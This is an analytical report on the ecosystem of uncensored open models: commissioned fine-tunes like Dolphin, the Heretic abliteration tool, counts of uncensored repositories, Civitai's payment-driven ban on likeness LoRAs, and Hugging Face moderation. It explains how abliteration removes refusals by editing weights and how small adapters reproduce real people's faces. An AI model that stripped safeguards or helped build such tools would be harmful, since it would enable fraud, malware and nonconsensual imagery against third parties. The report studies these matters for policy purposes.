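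10a Labs also found 77 code repositories on GitHub that use either Venice's paid service or its Dolphin model. They include chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals. The count doesn't separate developers who took the free weights from those who became customers. An AI classifier judged 25% of all the applications in the study to be explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its judgments by hand, and 10a Labs doesn't give a separate percentage for Venice.

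The commission gave the community a free model that someone else had paid for. It may also help Venice's business, because the company's name is in the model's title and therefore on most copies. Community members repackaged the model for home computers at no cost to Venice. The company also benefits from volunteers' work by selling a model altered with Heretic, a free tool for removing refusals.

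Dolphin's developers were already making uncensored versions of Mistral's models, and would probably have made something similar without Venice. The commission may have affected which model they worked on and when, and Venice's marketing may have brought the result more users. The commission was still a more direct influence than a16z's grant, because Venice specified the model's behaviour.

### Should users decide?

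Hartford defended user control mainly on grounds of ownership and lawful use. Arete adds a case in which the developer's restrictions seem to serve a government. Nous asked Qwen3.8-27B 803 questions on subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy. A judge model classified 22% of the answers as adopting the Chinese state's account. After Nous's training, that share fell to 0.9%, and the model also stated more of the required facts. Someone who needs an honest answer about Chinese surveillance is better off with the altered model, which Nous could train only because Alibaba released the weights.

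Nous wrote the test, however, and it covers only Chinese government propaganda. A model that had replaced a pro-Beijing bias with a pro-Washington one could score very well on it. Users who choose a model for its values may also be choosing one whose answers match what they already believe.

The stronger objection concerns people other than the user. Nous Research has said its mission is to support the "unrestricted availability and use" of open models, yet its benchmark gives credit for refusing to help with trafficking or harm to children, whatever the user's values. Nous thereby accepts that models should refuse some requests because they would harm others. The same reasoning could cover help with malware or a weapon, which leaves a dispute about where to draw the line and how well a model can tell which side a request falls on.

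Sales are a poor guide to that line, because customers pay for a model that helps them, while the victim of a fraud written with it has no way to affect Venice's revenue. Venice can close an account or change what its paid service will answer, but it has no such control over the 73 copies.

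## Heretic and the falling cost of removing refusals

Dolphin and Hermes needed training runs that someone had to fund. In late 2025, the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that weakens a model's refusals without further training. It can run on an ordinary computer, so funders may have even less to withhold than they did with Dolphin.

### What Heretic does, and who paid for it

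Heretic automates abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly so that it refuses less. A language model represents each request internally as long lists of numbers, and in 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that one pattern in those numbers largely determines whether the model refuses. Abliteration builds on this finding by altering the weights so that the model can no longer form the pattern. The model learns nothing new, whereas Dolphin and Hermes also learned skills and a style from their training data.

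Before Heretic, abliteration required someone who understood a model's internals and could write code to change them. 10a Labs credits Weidmann's program with reducing the work to a single command. The law firm Akerman summarised a Financial Times test from May 2026 in which removing a model's refusals took under ten minutes and no special hardware. Running a home computer for ten minutes costs a few cents in electricity. Weidmann said that the refusals in Google's Gemma 4 were removed within 90 minutes of its release. By comparison, Dolphin 2.9 took 480 hours of data-centre chip time in 2024.

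Akerman also states that an altered model keeps all its abilities and will comply with any request, which is too strong as a general claim. In a 2025 study that 10a Labs cites, Sokhansanj found that modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones. That study predates Heretic, which may produce better results.

Heretic's home page credits Weidmann and other contributors but names no funder or sponsor, and the project's code page named none in March 2026. A donor may have preferred to stay anonymous, but Dolphin's developers thanked their sponsors at length, and Heretic probably required Weidmann's time more than money. Even if a funder exists, it could not end the project now by withdrawing, because Heretic's licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, lets anyone copy the program and continue developing it.

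### What 10a Labs counted

The most detailed evidence on what happened next is the 10a Labs study, from September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known producers had published. This turned up 17,727 repositories, the pages where people post models or data. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 dated from January 2024 to early March 2026:

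- 3,471 original uncensored models, whose makers had removed the refusals themselves
- 8,164 repackaged copies
- 547 merges, which blend an uncensored model with others
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards

As with the GitHub applications, nobody checked the sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models its search missed. The count probably leaves out any model whose name and card didn't indicate its purpose.

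At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated. Three accounts, mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364), made 52% of the copies. mradermacher takes requests from the public. Triangle104 apparently selected uncensored models by keyword, while RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and seems to have included uncensored ones incidentally.

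### How much of the rise Heretic explains

Developers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Heretic models first appeared in November 2025 and made up 132 of that month's originals, or 55.5%. Their share was 54% in early 2026. Heretic's users were also more likely to publish again, with 49% publishing only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning methods.

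Heretic probably caused a good part of the increase, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused all of it. If Heretic's users made 54% of 338 originals a month, people using other methods made about 155, up from 89. Some of those 155 may be Heretic models, since 21% of originals in the study carry no sign of the method used. If not, that part of the rise has another cause, such as growing demand or better base models. Some of Heretic's users would also have used an older method if Weidmann had never released his.

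The figure of 89 is an average over almost two years, which hides any growth during that time, so the jump in late 2025 may have been smaller than it looks. 10a Labs also collected its data in 2026, so it would have missed models that people uploaded in 2024 and later deleted.

More original uncensored models do not necessarily lead to more use, either. One account applied Heretic to 72 families of base model in 79 days. A tenth uncensored version of the same model adds little for someone who already has the first. On GitHub, the number of new applications that use uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, before Heretic's release, and 10a Labs links it to the growth of Ollama, the program whose catalogue also helped Dolphin reach many developers.

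### Why other studies found more

Two studies from 2025 reported far more than 3,471 uncensored models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, by Lin, Li and colleagues, found 11,598, and Sokhansanj profiled 8,608.

Lin and colleagues started with 1,218 models they had labelled as uncensored and 171 labelled datasets, then mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and from their training data. A model made by training an uncensored model further on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored too, even if its model card doesn't mention refusals. The team used machine learning to apply this principle and extend the labels across the map. They tested a random sample of 84 models newly labelled uncensored and found that all of them were, so false positives are probably rare by the team's definition.

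That definition explains much of the difference. It covers any language model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had refusals to remove. One such base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads, and people have built various ordinary models on it. Lin and colleagues also counted compressed copies and merges. More than half of Sokhansanj's models were in a format meant for home computers, so many were probably repackaged copies too.

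| Study | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 3,471 | Originals only |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Originals, copies, merges and some base models |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Modified models, probably including many copies |

The two largest totals are close partly by coincidence, because 10a Labs left out everything from 2023, including Hartford's first models, but covered months after Lin and colleagues published. Journalists have given a different kind of figure, the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put it at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* gives over 6,500 tagged models for July. Tag counts depend on how uploaders label their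 work. The number of originals is a better guide to how often people remove refusals, and the number of copies is a better guide to how easy the results are to get.

### Why removing one original achieves little

When a hosting site takes down an uncensored model that other people have already repackaged, the copies still work. They are under different accounts, often in different formats, so a moderator would have to find each one. Some are also on other sites, and Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they studied had spread to five other hosting platforms. The site cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

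This protection is uneven. Roughly 1,800 of the 8,164 copies in the study are of models from one producer, huihui-ai. Other producers' originals average about 1.9 copies each, and many presumably have none. Taking down an obscure model might therefore remove it from public view, but anyone who wants it can often use Heretic to make a rough equivalent from the original developer's release. Copies matter more for fine-tunes such as Dolphin, which nobody can recreate by abliteration alone.

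Removing a busy repackager could have a larger effect. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The account had made 936 copies, or 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that copies of these remain elsewhere, but not how many. Users lost very little if mradermacher and others had repackaged most of the same models.

### Malicious and legitimate use

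10a Labs' classifier labeled 411 of the GitHub applications, or a quarter, explicitly malicious. That label covers applications designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and those whose content specifically exploits the missing safeguards. The other 1,232 were "ambiguous", meaning that people could use them for good or harmful purposes.

It can be hard to tell a criminal's hacking tool from a security tester's by reading a project page. The sample included 257 cybersecurity tools but only nine dedicated malware generators. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in total, or about seven each, so most probably have few users. But a serious criminal has no reason to publish code on GitHub.

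Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, for purposes that included erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse. One service, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings about uncensored models, and experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. At least 25.5% of the open models behind the web applications were being used in breach of their licence terms, so a licence alone evidently did not deter these operators.

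These findings show that people misuse uncensored models, but not how much harm those people could have done without them. That probably depends on how capable the model is. According to Transformer, Anthropic found in September 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on some known browser flaws, and that in separate tests it complied with every harmful request after its refusals were removed.

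The same abilities are useful to people testing their own defences. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The startup advertises the model for offensive security work that other models refuse. Because it sells access, it could also monitor how customers use the model, as the developer of a closed model can. WNYC's report gives other legitimate uses, such as catching criminals and helping the police simulate terrorist attacks.

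Weidmann told Transformer that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine." He has also compared AI to a search engine, which people can use in many ways. The comparison is fair for questions whose answers are already easy to find, but less convincing for a model that can write and correct an attack on a browser, which a search engine can't do.

The tone of a model's answers may matter too. Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, an American terrorism research centre, described to WNYC abliterated models that cheerfully praised the idea of making a bomb. Hunter worried about how such encouragement might affect someone with no other social contact. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn" about such models.

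### Who still has leverage

Funders of fine-tuning had little influence over refusals, and they have now lost most of it. They can still affect the quality of an uncensored model, since Heretic can't give a model the extra training that went into Hermes 4. But a user who only wants to remove refusals no longer needs someone like Hartford, or his sponsors, to do it.

Distributors have kept more influence. Three accounts make half of the repackaged copies, and Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications in the 10a Labs study, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. If Ollama dropped uncensored models from its catalogue, determined developers would find them elsewhere, but many others would probably use whatever was easiest to install. Companies that run models for customers matter most for the largest models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of repositories are for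 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which many laptops can run. The leading open models are far too big for a laptop, so most people who want an uncensored version will have to rent it from a company that has investors and suppliers.

The developers of the original models probably have the most leverage. By 10a Labs' figures, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each underlie roughly 30% of the uncensored repositories. The refusals these companies train into a model still affect people who use it as released, but hardly restrain anyone with Heretic. Developers also decide how capable a model to release and what to leave out of its training data, and abliteration can't reverse either decision. Removing refusals doesn't give a model knowledge it never learned, although someone might teach it that knowledge later, a problem that EleutherAI has studied.

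A single developer's caution may achieve little, because people who remove refusals work on whatever good models are available. Chinese models rose from 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Qwen's wide use rather than any preference for Chinese models. If Meta's investors had persuaded it to hold back a model during that period, many people who remove refusals would probably have used Alibaba's instead. Safety conditions on base-model funding would therefore have to cover several competing developers, in more than one country, to have much effect on what the community can uncensor.

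## Civitai, its investor and its payment processors

Nobody knows how many people would stop using uncensored text models if Ollama or a large repackager dropped them. A similar removal has already happened with image models. In May 2025, Civitai, an American site for sharing them, banned every model that reproduces a real person's appearance, and tens of thousands of models were removed. Civitai's lead investor was a16z, which had also given Hartford his grant, but the pressure for the ban came from companies that handle card payments.

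Justin Maier started Civitai in 2022 as a community project built around Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes images from written descriptions. Users upload models and post the images they make, and those without a suitable computer can generate images on the site. By November 2023, Civitai had 3 million registered users, according to TechCrunch's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023).

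Many of the images are sexual. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed over 40 million of them in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* and found that the share Civitai rated "not safe for work" (NSFW) rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Maier had argued that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above", though he may have been counting something else.

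### How a small file reproduces a face

About 96% of the models Wagner and Cetinic catalogued were adapters, add-on files that alter a full image model and can't make pictures alone. Adapters are usually made with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. An image model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning changes every number, whereas LoRA leaves the original table W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two much smaller tables. The model then uses W + BA.

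Suppose W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, or 9 million numbers. If B is 3,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 3,000, training adjusts only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. That is too few to teach a model to make pictures from scratch, but the model can already generate faces, so the adapter only has to teach it one more face.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people could make an adapter in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Users can also combine adapters. In September 2023, 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* described people using one adapter for a real woman's appearance with another for a sexual act. Neither file has to contain a sexual image of her, so the abuse is hard to spot by inspecting uploads one at a time.

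Civitai's rules at the time prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed a model of a real person to stay up if its example images were innocent. Gorwa and Veale noted in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that manual review before upload seemed to happen only when uploaders declared that a model represented a real person or a minor.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai by the end of 2024, with 14.9 million total downloads. Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 adapters with Civitai's "person of interest" flag, or 15% of all adapters in their count. The two figures are reassuringly close, although both would leave out models that nobody had labelled. Hawkins and colleagues also checked 2,083 likeness models by hand and found that 96% were of women.

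Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 people depicted by the models. Most were actors, adult performers and other public figures, but the researchers' method could only recognise people with a public record. Hawkins and colleagues found a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is unclear how many of these models people used for sexual images. Of the celebrity models, 0.1% had the tag "nsfw" and 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Uploaders had an obvious reason to avoid the "nsfw" tag, and nobody can observe what users generate on their own computers.

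### What makers earned

Civitai has a virtual currency called Buzz, which cost a dollar per 1,000 units. Users spend it on generating images and can tip the makers of models they like. Hawkins and colleagues found that the 34,439 celebrity models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, which is roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model.

In late 2023, Civitai added bounties, which let a user offer Buzz for a model or image and choose a winner from the entries. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that at least one early bounty targeted a private person with no significant online presence. Michele Alves, an influencer targeted by another bounty, told the reporter she didn't know what she could do about it.

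*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Most were for LoRAs, which the winner could share with everyone. Of the total, 323 were for the likeness of a real person, and 289 of those were for women. Only 24 of the 323 met the researchers' definition of NSFW, but a likeness model requested with innocent pictures can still make explicit ones.

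The average payment was $6.00 for NSFW bounties and $5.30 for the rest, and the recorded total was about $27,000. Some requesters paid entrants outside the system, so the true total was higher. Even so, few people could have made a living from this. Bounties probably mattered more for showing makers what others wanted and making it seem normal to commission a stranger's likeness. Wagner and Cetinic also mention a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models. One user had uploaded 975 of them.

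Makers could earn larger sums through Civitai's Creator Program, which divided a monthly cash pool among them in proportion to the Buzz each set aside. In Civitai's example, a maker with 2% of the Buzz in a $35,000 pool would get $700. The size of the pool depended on the company's revenue in the previous month. Civitai had tried advertising but switched it off after about three weeks, according to its *Path to Sustainability Ads Creators Program and Community Funding*. The company and its most successful makers therefore depended heavily on users' ability to pay by card.

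### What a16z did

a16z led a $5.1 million seed round, which *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023) reported in November. TechCrunch put the valuation at $20 million. The firm had not announced the investment when a reporter noticed five Civitai vacancies on its jobs board, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. It did not respond to a request for comment, and Civitai published a press release minutes after the reporter got in touch.

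a16z therefore gave 404 Media no reasons for investing. The site's growth is the obvious commercial one, and the investment also fits the enthusiasm for open models that a16z expressed when it launched its grants that August. The vacancies were more than 30 days old, so a16z may have agreed to invest before bounties existed. But 404 Media had already published 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, about thousands of sexual models on Civitai, in August 2023.

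There is no sign that a16z then asked for stricter rules. It may have done so privately, as investors often do. But Civitai still allowed likeness models for a year and a half after the round. When it explained its rule changes in May and October 2025, it discussed payment companies at length and did not mention an investor.

### The rule changes

Civitai made some changes in the first two years. After 404 Media reported on abuse of its image generator in late 2023, it blocked prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. In August 2024 it banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. Civitai also had a notice reminding users that it allowed only non-sexual images of real people, but the notice was missing from 42% of the NSFW bounties for real people.

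On August 30, 2024, about a week after the bounty ban, Civitai announced in Civitai's *Paddle* (2024) that it had moved to a new payment provider. The timing hints at a connection, but nothing in the announcement confirms one. The link to payments is much clearer in 2025:

- In January, payment processors told Civitai to remove all NSFW content or lose their services. Civitai (2025) disclosed this nine months later.
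- In April, Civitai banned content depicting incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. It also stopped content based on real people from earning money and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.
- On May 20, in Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), the company told users that its processor would leave that Friday anyway. The processor left on May 22, a day early and without warning.
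- Also on May 22, it announced the ban on real people in Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025). The ban covered public figures and private individuals, in innocent pictures as well as sexual ones.

Civitai expected to take cards again within a month. Instead, it relied on cryptocurrency, gift cards and other substitutes all summer, and the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October the company turned Civitai Green, until then a filtered view of the main site, into a separate platform that had no NSFW content and accepted cards through Stripe, a large payment processor. On both sites, users could no longer spend free Buzz, which they earned through activity, on NSFW images.

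Civitai has since further separated mature content from the rest. Sogni, a competitor, reports in *Civitai alternative* that mature content moved to civitai.red in April 2026 and that the site accepts only cryptocurrency. According to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a model can now have one listing on each site, with shared files, reviews and download count. Civitai checks the civitai.com listing for mature content. In November it introduced paid commissions, for which it holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the work.

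### Payment partners, laws and the press

In its May 22 announcement, Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish putting the ban in place that week. It then cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. Wagner and Cetinic read the announcement as mainly about complying with regulation, but the payment partners' requirement better explains the ban's timing and breadth.

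The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms a year to set up a system for removing them on request. The AI Act, as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, requires providers to make synthetic media identifiable. The announcement gives an innocent picture of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones as an example of what had to be removed, but neither law required Civitai to delete such a picture within days.

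The laws may still have influenced the payment companies, whose lawyers could anticipate legislation. The laws also give Civitai a reason to keep the ban now that its talks with those partners have failed to restore card payments on the main site. But Civitai has been willing to give up a market to avoid a law's demands. Wagner and Cetinic note that it restricted access from the United Kingdom after deciding that the Online Safety Act was too burdensome to comply with.

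Press coverage is the hardest cause to isolate. In April, Civitai spoke of growing scrutiny from regulators, legislators and the public. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* lists 404 Media's reporting among the pressures on Civitai, but 404 Media published the article and has an interest in that conclusion. It had questioned Stripe about Civitai in September 2023, but card payments continued for another 20 months. The reports probably helped make Civitai an embarrassing customer, but they did not cause the ban by themselves.

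### Why a payment company had more leverage

a16z had already invested in Civitai by November 2023. At a $20 million valuation, the whole round bought between a fifth and a quarter of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the new money. A stake of that size would not normally be enough to overrule a founder. The investment also gave a16z a reason to want more users and sales, which strict rules put at risk in the short term.

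A payment processor has much less to gain from any one customer than an investor does. Stripe's standard fee in 2023 was 2.9% plus 30 cents, or about 45 cents on the $5 monthly membership that Civitai sold then. The processor has to weigh that income against its reputation, possible legal trouble and its relationship with the card companies. It can also drop a customer within days, and the customer loses sales immediately.

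Similar pressure from other suppliers has had less effect. OctoML, which supplied computing for Civitai's image generator, ended its contract after 404 Media's reports in late 2023. Civitai soon told users it had found a possible replacement and might be able to restore NSFW generation the next day. In 2025, by contrast, it spent months approaching payment processors that specialise in risky businesses. Changing processors doesn't solve the problem if they all have to satisfy the same few card networks.

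The payment companies demanded in January that Civitai remove all NSFW content, but Civitai refused to do so on its main site, even after losing more than half its Buzz buyers. It gave up likeness models, which were about 15% of its adapters and already a legal worry, but kept the sexual content that made up most of its images. In May the company had said it had enough cash for "months of runway". If some of that cash came from the seed round, a16z's money may have helped Civitai resist the processors.

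Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from July 31, 2025. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it was removing Stability's core models from its generator to comply. Civitai offered the models to millions of users, so it could not ignore the policy with as little risk as a person running Stable Diffusion at home.

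### Lawful content and Tensor.Art

Civitai complained that some payment companies treat generative AI sites as high-risk, particularly if they allow mature content, "even when it's legal and moderated". A processor earning 45 cents on a sale won't pay for the time and evidence needed to decide whether the person in a picture consented, since refusing the whole category is cheaper. That removes the abuse, but also satire, fan art, portraits made with the subject's permission, and drawings of fetishes that involve no real person.

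Processors don't apply such rules consistently, either. In 2023, Stripe's published policy prohibited pornography, but the company processed Civitai's payments and took a share of sales on the site, where people made pornographic images of performers without their consent. Performers could lose their Stripe accounts for selling such images of themselves. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in the coalition's survey had reported a ban from Stripe.

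In July 2025 the pressure reached Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. It also switched off its tool for importing models from Civitai. Its announcement, quoted by 404 Media (2025), attributed the changes to the controversy on Civitai over real people and to mandatory requirements from credit card organisations. Makers hoping to move their banned models to Tensor.Art lost that option within two months.

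### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Wagner and Cetinic. Both academic counts are lower, but they stopped around the end of 2024, when users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month. At that rate there would have been about 46,000 by May.

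Civitai had given uploaders a short period to retrieve their files. Volunteers used that time to organise an archive through the chat service Discord, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them, so users had to know about a separate website that matched each model's old name or address to the new copy.

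The same website can look up a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Renaming a file doesn't change its hash, so a hosting site with Wagner and Cetinic's list could find exact copies automatically. Uploaders could avoid a match by altering each file slightly, but they would have to do this for thousands of models.

The 5,000 copies are about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and there may be more elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models shared on the anonymous forum 4chan by people making sexual images of others. Of 1,451 models whose publishers described them as NSFW, 60% were LoRAs of a specific person. Nearly all the links led to one public archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still available. People who already belong to these communities can evidently still get these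 models.

The ban probably made more difference to everyone else. Before it, anyone could search a popular website for a name and find the model, with example pictures and reviews. Makers have also lost the tips, rankings and large audience that Civitai gave them. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Neither the academic studies nor the reporting can show how many fewer images people made, because most of this happens on private computers.

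The ban offers less protection to someone whose abuser knows them. An ex-partner with 20 photographs and a good graphics card can still train a model at home. Removing bounties and public likeness models at least makes such a model harder to get for people without the equipment or skill to train one. Civitai also no longer relies entirely on uploaders' honesty, since it now lists automatic detection of celebrities and other real people among its checks.

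### Should payment companies decide?

The case against leaving such decisions to payment companies is serious. They are unelected, they usually negotiate in private, and a website has little chance to contest their judgment before they cut off its payments. Civitai's processor left early and without warning, after Civitai had already changed its rules to satisfy it. Civitai has responded by planning software that would let other people run their own versions of the site, beyond the reach of any "payment processor, a government, or any other gatekeeper". If the plan succeeds, future bans could be much harder to enforce.

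Still, the women whose likenesses the models reproduced had no say in Civitai's decisions either. Before the ban, they could ask the site to remove a model, but only if they knew it existed. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in 2023 why payment companies and other infrastructure providers were supporting and profiting from these services. A processor that takes a fee from every sale is already involved, so refusing the payments isn't obviously more intrusive than accepting them.

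The likeness ban is easier to defend than the April rules on fetishes and hypnosis because it reduced access to tools for harming identifiable people without their consent. Its main fault is that it also removed harmless and consensual uses, which Civitai says it hopes to restore through a system for verifying consent. The April rules restricted lawful fiction, and it is much harder to find a real person they protected.

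Without pressure from the payment companies, Civitai would probably have kept most of its likeness models in 2025 and removed individual ones on request. Its 2024 ban on bounties for real people suggests it was already moving towards tighter rules, though it had little success enforcing them. New laws would eventually have required faster removal of sexual images, but they might not have covered the models used to make those images.

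## How Hugging Face decides which models to host

Hugging Face, where volunteers re-uploaded some of the models Civitai had banned, had its own dispute over a harmful model in the summer of 2022. At the time it had no content policy that covered the case.

### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a notorious meeting place for the far right. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, he used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run a chatbot that posted on the board more than 30,000 times. He also put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browser.

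Critics gathered in *Decision to Post*, a public discussion that KCramer had opened on the model's page. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined three days after the model went online. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said that after a lot of internal debate the company would keep hosting the model if Kilcher clearly warned people about its problems and the browser demo stayed off to make the model harder to use.

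Delangue thought researchers could learn from a model trained on 4chan posts. Large language models are already trained on some material from sites like 4chan, and GPT-4chan could help people study that material. GPT-4chan had also scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. This suggested that the test was flawed.

Several commenters replied that the demo was less of a risk than the weights. A visitor to the demo could generate only one message at a time, while someone with the weights could automate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. A doctor who worked on safety research suggested requiring applicants to describe their project and sign an agreement before getting access, as is done for medical databases. Kilcher asked his critics to name a concrete harm that people could do with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-J or a list of swear words. Nobody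 in the thread gave a very good answer, though one user who tried the demo with ordinary tweets got abuse or conspiracy theories three times out of four.

Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for gating models and switched it on for GPT-4chan. It eventually blocked access altogether. The company didn't explain in the thread why the gate wasn't enough, but commenters had already pointed out that people had downloaded the model over a thousand times. One user had also copied the weights to the Internet Archive, so the model was still available after Hugging Face stopped distributing it.

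### What a host can do short of removal

Gorwa and Veale compared Hugging Face, Civitai and the code-sharing site GitHub. They argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or videos because a model is both content and a tool. It may reproduce illegal material from its training data. People can also use it in ways its maker never planned, so a moderator has to guess what they will do with it and can't judge it just by looking, as with a photograph.

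Hosts have therefore tried measures other than deletion. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes several that the company could use when the community flags a model as high-risk. The table also lists licences and disabled demos.

| Measure | What changes | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower visibility | The model drops out of trending lists and feeds | Download it from a direct link |
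| Audience label | Visitors see a warning first | Click through |
| Disabled demo | Nobody can try the model in a browser on its page | Download and run it |
| Gate | Users must accept conditions or get approval | Share copies once they have the files |
| Use-restricted licence | The maker forbids listed uses | Ignore it, if nobody checks |
| Removal or a full block | Downloads from that page end | Use copies kept elsewhere |

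Much of Hugging Face's moderation depends on the uploader's cooperation. According to the company's *Moderation* guide, reporting a model opens a public discussion, in which the uploader can reply. Hugging Face considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. In one case, reported in no-mad's *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member asked the owner of a demo to add safeguards and warned that the company might otherwise have to act.

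The audience label, "Not-For-All-Audiences", works much the same way. Anyone can propose it, but the uploader normally has to accept the change. The same staff member proposed it for an unfiltered model in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, and the user Impulse2000 proposed it for an abliterated image model in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*. One 2025 study found the label on only 16.5% of the uncensored models it identified.

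That figure is low if, as the user's title implies, everyone expects uncensored models to carry the label. But the label mainly protects visitors from sexual or violent material they didn't want to see, so someone who removes refusals from a coding model may reasonably think it doesn't apply. Even if every uploader used the label, the models would be just as easy to download.

### What the content policy bans

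By June 2023, about a year after GPT-4chan, Hugging Face was updating its content policy. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how others represent them. It wanted users and uploaders to settle disputes between themselves and planned to intervene "only when necessary".

The current policy is dated April 10, 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, shows the same version still in use on October 21, 2026, on its page *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face forbids all sexual content involving minors, and any sexual content used for harassment or made without explicit consent. Its other prohibitions include hate speech, terrorist content, private information published without permission and intellectual property infringement, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content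 Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

Another rule covers models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend an account, and a user who disagrees can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate content outside these categories as machine learning develops. ConductAtlas points out that this clause contains no criteria and doesn't require the company to notify the user.

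The categories that ConductAtlas quotes do not include models that merely lack refusals, so Hugging Face allows them by default. This makes practical sense because a ban on every model that doesn't refuse would also remove many base models, which researchers and companies need as a starting point. Base models have usually had no training in refusing requests.

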